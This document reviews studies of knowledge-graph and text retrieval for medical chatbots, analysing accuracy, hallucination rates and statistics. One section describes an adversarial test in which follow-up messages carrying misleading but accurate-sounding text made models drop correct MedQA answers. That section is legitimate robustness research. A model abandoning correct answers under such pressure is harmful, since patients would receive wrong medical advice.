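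The graph-only version used a graph that a program extracted from the instructions by fixed rules. The graph had eight types of entity, including symptoms, medications and self-care actions, and five relations, including "managed with" and "requires escalation to". For each question, this version found matching entities, followed relations for up to two hops and kept at most 16 facts. It also fetched the passages those facts came from, about eight per question.

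The hybrid version ran both searches, then searched the text again using entity names from the graph facts, and merged the results into ten pieces of evidence. If it declined to answer a question about certain topics, such as medication or recovery times, and the text-only version had a valid answer, the program used that answer word for word.

The clinical team wrote 250 questions: 200 routine ones, with ten in each of 20 categories such as pain, diet and driving; 20 describing emergencies; and 30 unrelated to surgery, such as "Who won the game?" Three clinicians marked all 750 answers as correct or incorrect without knowing which version had produced them, and the majority verdict counted. To be marked correct, the chatbot had to tell patients to get urgent help in an emergency and decline to answer irrelevant questions.

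The clinicians agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.854. When an answer counted as correct only if all three clinicians accepted it, accuracy fell by 14.4 points for the graph-only version, 2.4 for the text-only version and 1.2 for the hybrid.

### Accuracy

| | Graph only | Text only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 250 questions | 56.0% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| 200 routine questions | 49.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
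| 20 emergencies | 65.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 30 irrelevant questions | 93.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Completeness, from 1 to 5 | 2.70 | 4.64 | 4.73 |
| Average time per question | 6.7 s | 4.6 s | 10.7 s |

The row for routine questions is derived from the published totals, which combine routine questions and emergencies.

Text retrieval beat graph retrieval by almost 39 points. Prabha and colleagues conclude that using retrieval matters more than which method is used. Their results don't support this. The graph-only version also retrieves, so the largest difference in the study is between two retrieval methods.

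The hybrid's lead over the text-only version is much smaller. Both were right on 237 questions and both were wrong on eight. The hybrid alone was right on the other five, and the text-only version was never right when the hybrid was wrong. If the two were equally good, each of these five questions would be equally likely to favour either version, so the probability of all five favouring the same one is

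p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The researchers compared three pairs of versions, which gave three chances of a false positive, so they multiplied the p-value by three. The adjusted p was 0.188, well above the usual limit of 0.05. The result would have been significant if seven questions had favoured the hybrid and none the text-only version. But the text-only version made only 13 mistakes, which left little room for improvement.

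Three of the five questions were irrelevant ones that the hybrid correctly declined but the text-only version did not. A graph of postoperative care contains nothing about the weather or last night's game, and Prabha and colleagues credit good refusals to a filter that all three versions share. Small random differences in the model's output may therefore explain the gap. On the 200 routine questions, the hybrid led by two answers, 199 to 197.

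### Where the graph alone failed

The graph-only version answered none of the ten diet questions correctly. It got only two out of ten right on each of nausea and vomiting, sexual activity, and travel and driving. It did much better on pain management (nine out of ten) and on alarm signs, sutures, and the need for help at home (eight out of ten each).

Prabha and colleagues blame much of this on entity linking. "Can I have a bath?" did not match the graph's entity for shower restrictions, and "my scar is itchy" did not match "wound pruritus". The graph's design may also have contributed, because none of its eight entity types is for food, so dietary advice would have to be stored as a self-care action or left out. Questions about diet or travel also tend to need several instructions together, so single facts answer them poorly.

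By an automatic measure, the retrieved material contained about 70% of the content of the reference answers for the graph-only version, 80% for the text-only version and 85% for the hybrid. The graph-only version trailed the text-only version by about 9 points on this measure but by 39 points in accuracy. The graph search may have found nothing useful for some questions, which an average would not show. The model may also have made poor use of the graph's evidence, even with the linked passages beside it.

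The paper reports a "precision" of 98.2% for the graph-only version and describes the version as accurate when it answers. This is misleading. The formula counts only the two irrelevant questions that the version wrongly answered as false positives:

precision = 112 ÷ (112 + 2) = 98.2%

The 108 wrong or failed answers to clinical questions count as false negatives, so they don't lower the precision. In the logs, this version abstained on only 0.8% of questions. That figure evidently leaves out some refusals, since this version declined 28 irrelevant questions, but it is no evidence that the version usually abstained when it lacked an answer.

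These results apply to one fairly crude graph. Prabha and colleagues chose not to connect it to UMLS or another standard vocabulary, partly because most hospitals' instructions have no such links. They expect a better-connected graph to do better and describe 56% as a floor.

### Emergencies

The hybrid and text-only versions each handled 15 of 20 emergency questions correctly, even though the graph's "requires escalation to" relation was meant to link symptoms to urgent action. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for each version is wide, from 53% to 89%.

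Fourteen of the emergencies were severe, such as heavy bleeding or sudden breathlessness, and all three versions handled 12 of these correctly. The text-only version and the hybrid both missed a patient with a hot, swollen and painful leg, which can mean a blood clot, and a patient who had suddenly lost feeling in an arm. Of the six less severe cases, such as a dislodged drain or an infected wound, the text-only version and the hybrid each got three right and the graph-only version got one.

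All three versions check for signs of an emergency before they retrieve anything. Prabha and colleagues recommend stricter keyword rules at that step, which would send patients who report symptoms like a swollen leg straight to emergency services. They also say a clinician should review every answer before a patient sees it.

### Hallucination risk according to a judge model

The clinicians only marked answers as right or wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed hallucinations by comparing each answer with the reference answer. The researchers defined hallucinations as fabrications, contradictions, misleading details, or unsafe advice that the reference did not support, and instructed the model to treat omissions separately. It scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted answers scoring 3 or more as free of hallucination.

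The resulting "hallucination risk" was 0.436 for the graph-only version (109 of 250 answers), 0.132 for the text-only version (33 of 250) and 0.108 for the hybrid (27 of 250).

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so it may miss its own factual errors. The reference answers help catch these errors only where they cover the claim being judged. Models can also favour their own writing style, but this bias should affect all three versions about equally because the same model wrote them all.

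The judge and the clinicians also disagreed on many answers. The judge flagged 33 of the text-only version's answers as hallucinated, while the clinicians marked only 13 as wrong, so at least 20 of the flagged answers were acceptable to most of the clinicians. The judge may have flagged small errors that did not make the whole answer wrong, or penalised true statements that were not in the reference. Its separate safety score put the text-only version one answer ahead of the hybrid.

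In relative terms, the hybrid's risk was 18.2% lower than the text-only version's:

(0.132 − 0.108) ÷ 0.132 = 18.2%

The paper's 95% confidence interval for this reduction, 4.6% to 32.8%, excludes zero, which suggests a real difference. But its significance test gives an adjusted p of 0.771, which is consistent with no difference.

The test and the interval disagree partly because only the test corrects for three comparisons, but without the correction p would still be about 0.26. The two results also seem to come from different data. The hybrid had six fewer flagged answers overall. For the interval to stay above zero, nearly every disagreement between the two versions would have to favour the hybrid. For example, the judge might have flagged only the text-only answer on six questions and only the hybrid's answer on none. A p of 0.26 would instead fit roughly 17 questions of the first kind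 and 11 of the second. The researchers may have used the five-point scores for one calculation and the yes-or-no verdicts for the other.

The interval is probably the less reliable of the two. The paper gives an interval of 70.4% to 79.8% for the hybrid's reduction relative to the graph-only version. Even in the most favourable case, 250 yes-or-no verdicts should give an interval of about 67% to 83%, so the method seems to produce intervals that are too narrow. Prabha and colleagues themselves treat the difference between the hybrid and the text-only version as not significant.

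### How much the fallback explains

The fallback supplied 112 of the hybrid's 250 answers, or 44.8%. These answers are identical to the text-only version's, so the graph cannot have improved them. Prabha and colleagues tried to estimate the risk in the other 138 answers, which the hybrid wrote itself. They assumed that the fallback answers had the text-only version's average risk:

0.108 = (0.448 × 0.132) + (0.552 × risk in the other answers)

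This gives a risk of 0.089, about a third lower than 0.132. The paper describes this as an estimate based on an assumption, not a measurement.

The assumption matters a great deal. If the judge gave identical answers the same verdict, each flagged fallback answer adds one to each version's total. The table shows how the results for the other 138 questions depend on how many of the 112 fallback answers the judge flagged.

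| Flagged fallback answers | Text-only risk on the other 138 | Hybrid risk on the other 138 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.9% | 19.6% | 18% |
| 7 | 18.8% | 14.5% | 23% |
| 15 (about average) | 13.0% | 8.7% | 33% |
| 22 | 8.0% | 3.6% | 55% |
| 27 | 4.3% | 0% | 100% |

The hybrid's risk could be anywhere from zero to nearly 20%. In every row, the hybrid has six fewer flagged answers than the text-only version, and this difference is the only evidence of a reduction. Dividing the same six answers by a smaller number makes the reduction look larger.

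The fallback questions were probably easier than average. The fallback rule seems to apply mainly to routine topics, and ten of the 13 mistakes that clinicians found in the text-only version's answers were on emergencies or irrelevant questions. If the fallback questions were easier, the hybrid's own risk was higher than 0.089. But the questions the hybrid declined may have been hard. The researchers could settle this without a new experiment by counting the flagged answers among the 112.

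If the published fallback rule is complete, the hybrid declined to answer 112 questions that the text-only version could answer, even though the hybrid had more evidence. The graph's facts may have displaced useful passages or made the model more likely to decline. Elsewhere, the paper describes the rule more loosely, saying it applies when the graph does not improve the answer. Running the hybrid without the fallback would show how well it does alone.

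### What the Mayo Clinic study leaves open

Even the hybrid's small lead might not come from the graph. The hybrid also searched the text twice and could use ten pieces of evidence, while the text-only version could use eight passages. A text-only version with a second search might do just as well.

The researchers chose the settings using 50 of the 250 test questions and kept those questions in the final results, so all three scores may be slightly too high. They also did not test Gemini 2.5 Flash without retrieval. The model may be able to give much of the usual advice about showering or driving after surgery on its own, so the study cannot show how many of the 197 correct routine answers depended on the retrieved text.

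The clinical team, not patients, wrote the questions, and took the reference answers for the routine ones from the same instructions that the chatbot searched. Real patient messages contain spelling mistakes, raise several worries at once, and may ask about things the instructions don't cover. They would probably lower the text-only version's score, and could lower the graph-only version's score even more, given how that version handled "Can I have a bath?"

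### The systematic review's twelve studies

Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published up to April 2025, 12 of which involved knowledge graphs. They report that graphs reduced hallucinations by 25% to 45% and retrieval-augmented generation by 30% to 50%. The slightly higher figures for text retrieval are weak evidence of which method is better, because the two ranges come from different studies, which varied in their questions, models and definitions of hallucination.

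The range for graphs has no citation, so a reader can't tell which of the 12 studies produced the 45%. The review's section on graphs cites three works without giving a figure for any of them. One is a survey of language models in general. Another combined a graph with a store of text, so its result could not be credited to the graph alone. The third added key entities and other context to prompts.

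The missing citations matter because the review reports another of its figures inconsistently. Its summary table lists an 85% to 95% "reduction in hallucinations" for systems in which experts check the output, but the main text gives the same range as the accuracy of those systems. If expert checking raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%, errors fall by only 50%. The range for graphs could contain a similar mix-up.

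Basu and Huynh acknowledge that the evidence is weak. They rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality and note that most gave qualitative assessments instead of standard measurements. Seven of the 44 were themselves systematic reviews, so some experiments may be counted more than once.

More recent studies have similar gaps. In August 2026, Zhao, Miao and colleagues, in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed how researchers had tested 157 language model systems that use retrieval in health care, including 27 that used graphs. Only six of the 27 graph studies checked whether the graph had been built correctly. Of the 94 studies with human raters, 26 reported how well the raters agreed. The Mayo Clinic study is unusually informative by these standards because it reports how well its clinicians agreed and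 on how many questions the versions differed.

### Other comparisons of graph and text

Graph retrieval was more accurate than text retrieval in a study of questions for clinicians. In *Augmenting large language models with clinical knowledge graph*, Song, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested advice about intravenous fluids around the time of surgery, using 262 questions based on the records of 206 patients. Two clinicians marked the answers. Averaged over three language models, accuracy was 71.1% with graph retrieval, 62.5% with text retrieval and 52.7% with a plain question and no retrieval.

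Here too, the two methods differed in more than the use of a graph. In the graph version, a program first grouped related triplets, and a language model summarised each group in prose. For each question, the program fetched three findings from these summaries, and a language model picked the best one. The text version took the single closest passage. Some of the graph version's 8.7-point lead may come from the summaries or the extra selection step. Since the model read prose in both versions, the study mainly compares two ways of preparing and selecting text.

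Prabha and colleagues also cite an earlier study by the same team, *Graph retrieval augmented large language models* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025), as evidence that combining graph and vector retrieval improved diagnostic coverage of rare diseases by more than 25 points. The study tested two ways of searching the same graph and did not combine graph and vector retrieval. In one method, the language model wrote a formal database query. In the other, the program looked for entities similar to those in the question. The 25 points are the average gain of these two methods over no retrieval on questions linking facial features to diseases.

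The study still helps explain the Mayo Clinic result because it shows how much the method of searching a graph matters. On open-ended diagnosis of cases from an expert database, eight language models averaged 41.8% without retrieval, 48.3% with formal queries and 63.6% with the similarity search. One model, Gemini-pro, scored only 0.8% with formal queries because it could rarely write a valid one. These models are all old, and current ones would write better queries.

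Many other studies leave out text retrieval. For instance, *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* compares a model that uses a graph with one that uses no retrieval.

### Real messages from caregivers and patients

The largest reported advantage for a graph comes from IDinsight's *Evaluating GraphRAG vs. RAG on Real-World Messages* (2025), which used 320 messages from caregivers, collected through programmes run by the health organisation Last Mile Health. Each system matched each message to up to eight categories in IMNCI, a standard protocol for assessing sick children.

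| | Text retrieval | Graph retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Found every correct category | 56.6% | 83.0% |
| Found at least one | 87.8% | 97.3% |
| Returned nothing | 15 messages | 0 messages |
| Invented a category | 5 cases | 0 cases |

GPT-4o chose which of about 3,000 messages to include, decided their correct categories and scored the results, with no clinician involved in the scoring. It kept only messages that fit an IMNCI category, so the test left out anything the graph was not built to handle. IDinsight developed the graph system it tested, and it ran the text system once but averaged the graph system's results over three runs.

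The scores do not penalise wrong categories. Most messages had one or two correct categories, so a system that returned eight would usually be wrong about at least six. IDinsight argues that once the system has found a category, it can fetch the right treatment from the graph with complete reliability, but the system would fetch the treatment for a wrong category just as reliably.

The graph's advantage here is still plausible, because IMNCI sorts children by defined combinations of signs, and such rules are easy to represent in a graph. The Mayo Clinic's instructions, by contrast, were ordinary prose about baths, meals and car journeys, and turning them into triplets by fixed rules could lose much of what a patient needs to know.

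*Detecting Emergencies in Patient Portal Messages Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares four ways to pick out emergencies among messages that patients had sent to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The best one, which retrieved information from a knowledge graph, had an accuracy of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.98. It therefore missed about 2% of the emergencies, whereas the Mayo Clinic's hybrid mishandled 5 of its 20 (25%). The tasks were quite different, since the Vanderbilt system only had to sort messages, not write advice. A hospital could run a sorter like this before the chatbot, so that a message about a hot, swollen leg goes to a nurse instead of reaching the retrieval step.

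## When retrieved evidence makes answers worse

The Mayo Clinic comparison had no version without retrieval, so it could not show whether retrieved text ever harms an answer. Kim and colleagues, a team led from Yale, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, both with and without retrieved passages. Each model answered 100 questions that patients had sent to an online clinic and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, for a total of 800 responses across both conditions. Eighteen medical experts judged the passages, citations and answers. Both models scored slightly lower on accuracy with retrieval.

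### What the search returned

For each question, the program fetched the 16 passages closest to it in meaning from PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, medical textbooks and StatPearls, a collection of articles for clinicians. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one or more must-have statements in the reference answer.

For the patients' questions, only 28.1% of the passages were relevant, or about four or five out of 16. For 25% of these questions, no passage was relevant. Together the passages covered 53.6% of the must-have statements (an earlier version of the paper gave 40.0%), so even a model that used them perfectly would have had to supply nearly half of those statements from memory. Using only the top passage would not have helped, because it was irrelevant for 63% of these questions.

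The search did worse on the exam-style questions. Of the passages it retrieved, 15.3% were relevant, and for 37% of questions none were. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the long case histories, which contain many details besides the one that matters.

### The effect on accuracy

With retrieval, the share of responses that were entirely factual fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of individual statements that were factual fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama.

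Kim and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the falls in the number of factual whole responses, which were 12 out of 200 for GPT-4o and two out of 200 for Llama. Treating the answers with and without retrieval as separate samples gives a rough 95% interval for GPT-4o from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 3. For Llama, the interval runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 9.

A paired test would be more precise because both sets of answers are to the same questions, but it requires knowing how many answers changed in each direction. The drop in GPT-4o's accuracy would be statistically significant if retrieval made 21 correct answers wrong and corrected 9 wrong ones (p = 0.04), but not if it made 30 wrong and corrected 18 (p = 0.11), although the net loss is 12 answers in both cases. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary retrieval did not greatly improve GPT-4o's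 accuracy, and weaker evidence that it reduced it.

### Irrelevant citations

Both models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. GPT-4o cited an average of 2.6 irrelevant and 1.8 relevant passages per question, and Llama cited 1.6 and 1.2. The table gives the percentage of statements that the experts judged factual, grouped by the source the model cited for them.

| Source cited | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
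|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage | 97.1 | 93.8 |
| Irrelevant passage | 95.2 | 85.5 |
| Something outside the 16 passages | 96.4 | 85.0 |

Llama made errors more than twice as often when it cited an irrelevant passage as when it cited a relevant one. Some of this gap may arise because obscure questions are harder both to search for and to answer. GPT-4o's accuracy depended much less on what it cited. When Llama cited material outside the 16 passages, 77.2% of those citations could not be found online, and many had made-up titles or authors.

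Individual cases show more clearly how a retrieved passage can cause an error. When asked for the safest amount of Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, to take at one time, GPT-4o with retrieval replied that 400 mg was the safest dose. Kim and colleagues think it took the number from several retrieved studies in which 400 mg was the standard single dose for adults. Those studies had other purposes, such as comparing formulations, and do not show that 400 mg is safer than 200 mg.

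Another question was "Is poison ivy contagious between people?" The search returned text about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama answered by describing the character. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models correctly gave the length of the illness without retrieval but gave the length of the flu season with it.

### Omitted content

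Retrieval can also lead a model to omit something it would otherwise have included. The table shows how fully, in percent, the answers covered the must-have statements, first without retrieval and then with it.

| Support for the must-have statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| In a passage the model cited | 68.2 → 71.7 | 50.5 → 56.9 |
| In a passage it did not cite | 65.3 → 60.6 | 57.2 → 56.0 |
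| In none of the passages | 64.2 → 62.1 | 51.3 → 44.8 |

This is better evidence of harm than the citation figures, because each row compares the same model on the same statements. Llama's coverage of essential content that the passages did not mention was 6.5 points lower than when it answered from memory alone. It seems to have written about what the passages contained. If a search for the woman with the sore knee returned 16 passages about sprains, a model might leave out a warning about warfarin that it would have given without them.

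Overall, coverage of must-have statements fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 0.4 for GPT-4o.

### Adding unrelated documents

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, using four search methods and four collections of text. Retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points, and on multiple-choice questions it often lowered them. Mistral-7B, for example, averaged 75.7% without retrieval and between 68.6% and 72.3% with it.

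To separate poor searching from poor use of evidence, the researchers then chose 100 yes/no/maybe research questions for which a judge model considered the retrieved material sufficient to answer correctly. With one of the search methods, this material raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 41% to 66%, but Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 38% to 35%. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, Llama's accuracy dropped to 26%, and all five models did worse than with no retrieval, whichever search method supplied the relevant material.

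These scores call for some caution. Guessing among three answers would be right about a third of the time, so a score of 26% suggests that the extra documents changed the kind of answer the model gave. It may have answered "maybe" more often, which lowers the score here but can be sensible when the evidence is confusing. The study also reports a puzzling baseline of 83.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA without retrieval, compared with 67.2% in Kim and colleagues' tests. Differences in the prompts or sampled questions could explain the gap.

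Other studies are more favourable to retrieval. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared 40 configurations on MedQA and found that passages from medical textbooks significantly improved accuracy, perhaps partly because textbooks closely match exam questions. In *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark of medical retrieval, retrieval raised every model's average score, although most models did worse on one set of exam questions and the smaller ones gained nothing on MedQA.

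### Rewriting the search and filtering the results

Kim and colleagues tried to improve retrieval with two changes. The model first answers the question step by step, and the program uses this draft as the search query, much as HyKGE does with a graph. A second model then removes passages it classifies as irrelevant. The researchers trained this second model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 3,200 passages that the experts had labelled.

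The new queries raised the share of passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%. In tests against the experts' labels, however, only about 59% of the passages the filter kept were relevant, and it discarded about a third of the relevant ones.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions, with the change from no retrieval in brackets.

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
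|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 (+2.1) | 60.5 (+6.6) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 (+0.7) | 68.6 (+2.6) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 (−0.3) | 73.3 (+3.1) |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 (−1.1) | 72.0 (+0.6) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 (−1.4) | 73.3 (+1.3) |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 (+0.2) | 76.2 (+0.5) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 (−0.7) | 77.8 (+1.5) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 (−2.0) | 77.2 (−1.0) |
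| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 (−2.6) | 81.5 (−1.0) |

The repair improved on ordinary retrieval for every model, but the two strongest models still did best with no retrieval. Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.6 points (95% interval 4.6 to 8.6), and Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.6 (1.0 to 4.2). If the intervals for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are about as wide as the 70B model's, neither the gain of 0.5 nor the loss of 1.0 is clearly different from zero. By the same rough guide, GPT-5.4's loss of 2.6 points with ordinary retrieval is probably real. On clinical cases published by the JAMA journals, GPT-5.4 also lost 5.0 points with ordinary retrieval and 1.0 with the repair.

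A strong model already knows most of the answers, so a retrieved passage has more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. The effect also depends on how hard the questions are. On MedXpertQA, the hardest of the five sets, GPT-4o gained up to 6.6 points from the repair with the best-performing number of passages. The filter may also limit strong models, because an 8-billion-parameter model selects the passages given to GPT-5.4. A better filter might turn GPT-5.4's small loss into a gain.

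The trend suggests that models newer than GPT-5.4 would gain even less on questions like these. But the tests of the repair used exam questions and clinical cases, so they do not show whether it would have prevented the error about Advil or made answers to patients more complete.

### Misleading evidence later in a conversation

A chatbot that rebuilds its prompt at each turn can receive misleading evidence after it has already given the right answer. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,273 MedQA questions in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*. After a model answered, the next message presented a short text as relevant information the user had found and asked the model to reconsider. GPT-4.1 wrote each text to support a wrong option, with instructions to keep it medically accurate and not to contradict the right answer. As a control, other follow-ups asked the model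 to check its answer without adding information.

| Model | First answer | After requests to check (average) | After misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 84.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 89.9 | 32.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 84.4 | 27.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 64.1 | 24.4 |

The control shows that the added text caused most of the damage. Such text could mislead a model even if every sentence in it were true, so checking retrieved facts for accuracy would not be enough.

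Manczak and colleagues' tests do not fully support their conclusion that models resist misleading material much better in the first message than later in a conversation. They never put the texts used in later messages into the first message, where they instead used other tricks, such as mentioning that someone favoured a wrong option. When a later message used a similar trick, GPT-4.1 still averaged 89.5%, although Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 48.6%.

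The texts were also written to mislead, so the results show how badly a model can go wrong, not how often ordinary search results would cause such errors. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may be less likely to abandon a correct answer.

### Which lessons carry over to triplets

These studies used prose as evidence, so applying their results to a knowledge graph requires some inference. Irrelevant triplets can presumably distract a model as irrelevant passages do, but triplets are much shorter. MedRef's 25 triplets would take up a few hundred tokens, while 16 passages could take up several thousand. Length seems to matter, since Manczak and colleagues found that longer misleading texts did more harm with GPT-4.1 and MedGemma 27B, though the pattern was less clear with Claude Sonnet 4. A medical graph is also unlikely to cause a mix-up between a plant and a comic-book character.

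On the other hand, a passage may state conditions that a triplet leaves out. A study that used 400 mg of ibuprofen would normally report who took it and why, and a model may use those details to recognize that the study does not answer the patient's question. A triplet such as (ibuprofen, standard adult dose, 400 mg) omits them, and nothing in it indicates that the woman on warfarin is an exception.

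Few experiments directly test noisy triplets on medical questions. In the HyKGE study, plain graph retrieval lowered GPT-3.5's scores on both sets of Chinese exam questions, which suggests that irrelevant triplets can do harm. MedRef's "Weak Kg" test also suggests this, but it changed more than the filter. The noise tests on *GraphMed-LT* come closest to a medical conversation. In those tests, wrong relations did more harm than irrelevant retrieved triplets, which the researchers attribute to wrong relations distorting the structure through which the network passes information. But that system feeds triplets to the model as numbers, and a model that receives them as sentences might respond differently.

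*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a similar test of a program that checks medical answers against UMLS. The program performed worse after researchers deleted 20% of the entities at random or inserted 20% random relations. Errors in a graph can therefore affect how a program judges an answer, but this program did not write answers.

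Imperfect triplets can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues compared MedKGent, the graph they built, with SemMedDB, an established biomedical graph, on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. Both graphs improved on direct answering, and MedKGent's gains were larger. The graphs probably differ in both coverage and errors, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wrong triplets. A direct test would add a known number of false or reversed triplets, such as "warfarin raises fluconazole levels", to the prompt and have clinicians count how many appear in the replies to patients.

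### Evidence used to correct an answer

Another approach is to let the model answer before it sees any evidence, so that irrelevant material cannot distort the first draft. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) studied such a system in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), including 100 that described a patient. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split each answer into claims and compared each general claim with five retrieved pieces of guideline text. If GPT-4.1-mini judged that the text refuted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, up to three times. The researchers ran the system three times with each of four search methods, which produced 1,920 final answers.

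They then examined all 606 claims that the checker had flagged on its first pass:

| What the audit found | Claims |
|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim was right according to another source | 50 |
| The claim followed a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

Only 44.7% to 50.6% of flagged claims were false, depending on the search method. The best result came from limiting the search to the right guideline and section, which kept out text that matched the claim but applied to another situation.

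When the checker wrongly refutes a correct claim, the model has to "fix" it and can introduce an error. After grouping repeated claims, the researchers found 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly refuted, 15 of which ended up as errors. Of the claims that the checker still refuted in the final answers, 49 were wrong, and corrections had introduced 17 of these (35%).

The system still removed many more errors than it added. The number of false claims fell from 284 to 49, or by a factor of about six. Masimov and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare the original 284 false claims with the number of final answers in which they report genuine errors (32 of 1,920, or 1.7%).

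The 1.7% also excludes errors that the checker accepted. A clinician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, and from this sample the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about 450 wrong claims, or roughly one for every four answers if most of them remained after rewriting. The errors in the sample were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. One clinician did all the expert review, and another might have judged some claims differently.

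### Knowledge the model does not have

Most of the evidence against retrieval comes from questions whose answers have been in textbooks for years. Kim and colleagues argue that retrieval still matters for new guidelines, local protocols and patient records, which a model may never have seen in training. They cite a test in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs.

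The cardiology study supports the point about new guidelines. GPT-5.4 had to answer from memory about documents published between 2021 and 2025. Masimov and colleagues describe its typical error as drift, such as giving a value from an older edition or a threshold for a neighbouring patient group. Of the 59 distinct false claims they confirmed, 25 had a wrong number. An up-to-date source can correct such errors if the program finds the right passage.

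A hospital may have its own rule about when patients can lift a child after a particular operation, and a model that has not been given the hospital's leaflet cannot reliably state that rule. It also cannot account for a current warfarin prescription that the patient forgets to mention.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a program could search only when the model's own knowledge seems insufficient, and that developers should first test on a small set of questions whether retrieval helps. A strong model probably doesn't need to search to explain whether poison ivy is contagious, but it does to tell a patient which number to call tonight if a surgical drain comes out.

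## Checking a drafted answer against the graph

A program can check the model's draft against a knowledge graph instead of putting facts in the prompt. Masimov and colleagues similarly compared drafts with cardiology guidelines.

### Checking one claim about a drug interaction

Suppose a chatbot drafts this reply to the woman with the sore knee: "Ibuprofen can ease joint pain and is safe with warfarin. Avoid turmeric capsules, because they can strengthen warfarin's effect." A checking program splits the draft into claims, turns each claim into a triplet and links its entities to the graph. It then searches the graph for triplets that support or contradict each claim.

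| Claim | What the graph contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (ibuprofen, treats, joint pain) | The same triplet | Supported |
| (ibuprofen, safe with, warfarin) | (ibuprofen, interacts with, warfarin) | Contradicted |
| (turmeric, strengthens, warfarin) | No link between the two | Unknown |

To reach the second verdict, the program must treat "safe with" and "interacts with" as opposites. It can then give the model the conflicting triplet and ask for a revised sentence, such as "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor or pharmacist has agreed." It can also withhold the reply and refer her to a pharmacist, or flag the sentence for a clinician.

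This kind of check does not find omissions, such as a missing warning about bleeding, because it examines only the claims in the draft.

### A missing fact is not a false one

There are reports of turmeric strengthening warfarin's effect, but a graph may not include them. A program that treated every missing fact as false, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption, would then delete a useful warning from the drafted answer. The assumption suits a complete list such as a train timetable, but no medical graph is complete.

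When FAITH, the checker in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, can't match a claim's entities to UMLS, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. This avoids penalizing true claims about things the graph lacks, but it also means a reply loses no points for recommending an invented drug.

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, combine a graph with retrieved passages. One model estimates the probability p that the passages support a claim, and a separate program gives the claim a score s, from 0 to 1, for how well it fits the graph. The combined score is given by

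logit(combined) = β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s)

where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x)) and β sets the weight of the passages. Their example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. This is false, because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in these children. The passages did not mention the syndrome, so p was 0.93, but s was only 0.05. The combined score was 0.18, and the checker rejected the claim. These numbers imply a β of about 0.26, which gives the graph roughly three quarters of the weight.

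That much weight is harmful when s is low only because the graph lacks the fact. Ji and colleagues compared DRKG, a graph that covered 62.7% of the entity pairs in their claims, with BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies that covered 94.2%. For answers by one model, Meditron3-8B, adding DRKG raised the share of claims judged contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3%, while adding BioPortal raised it only to 15.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to claims wrongly judged contradicted because their entity pairs were missing from DRKG. But for another model, adding DRKG lowered the share from 20.7% to 10.4%. The program also calculates s differently for the two graphs, so coverage may not be the only cause of the difference.

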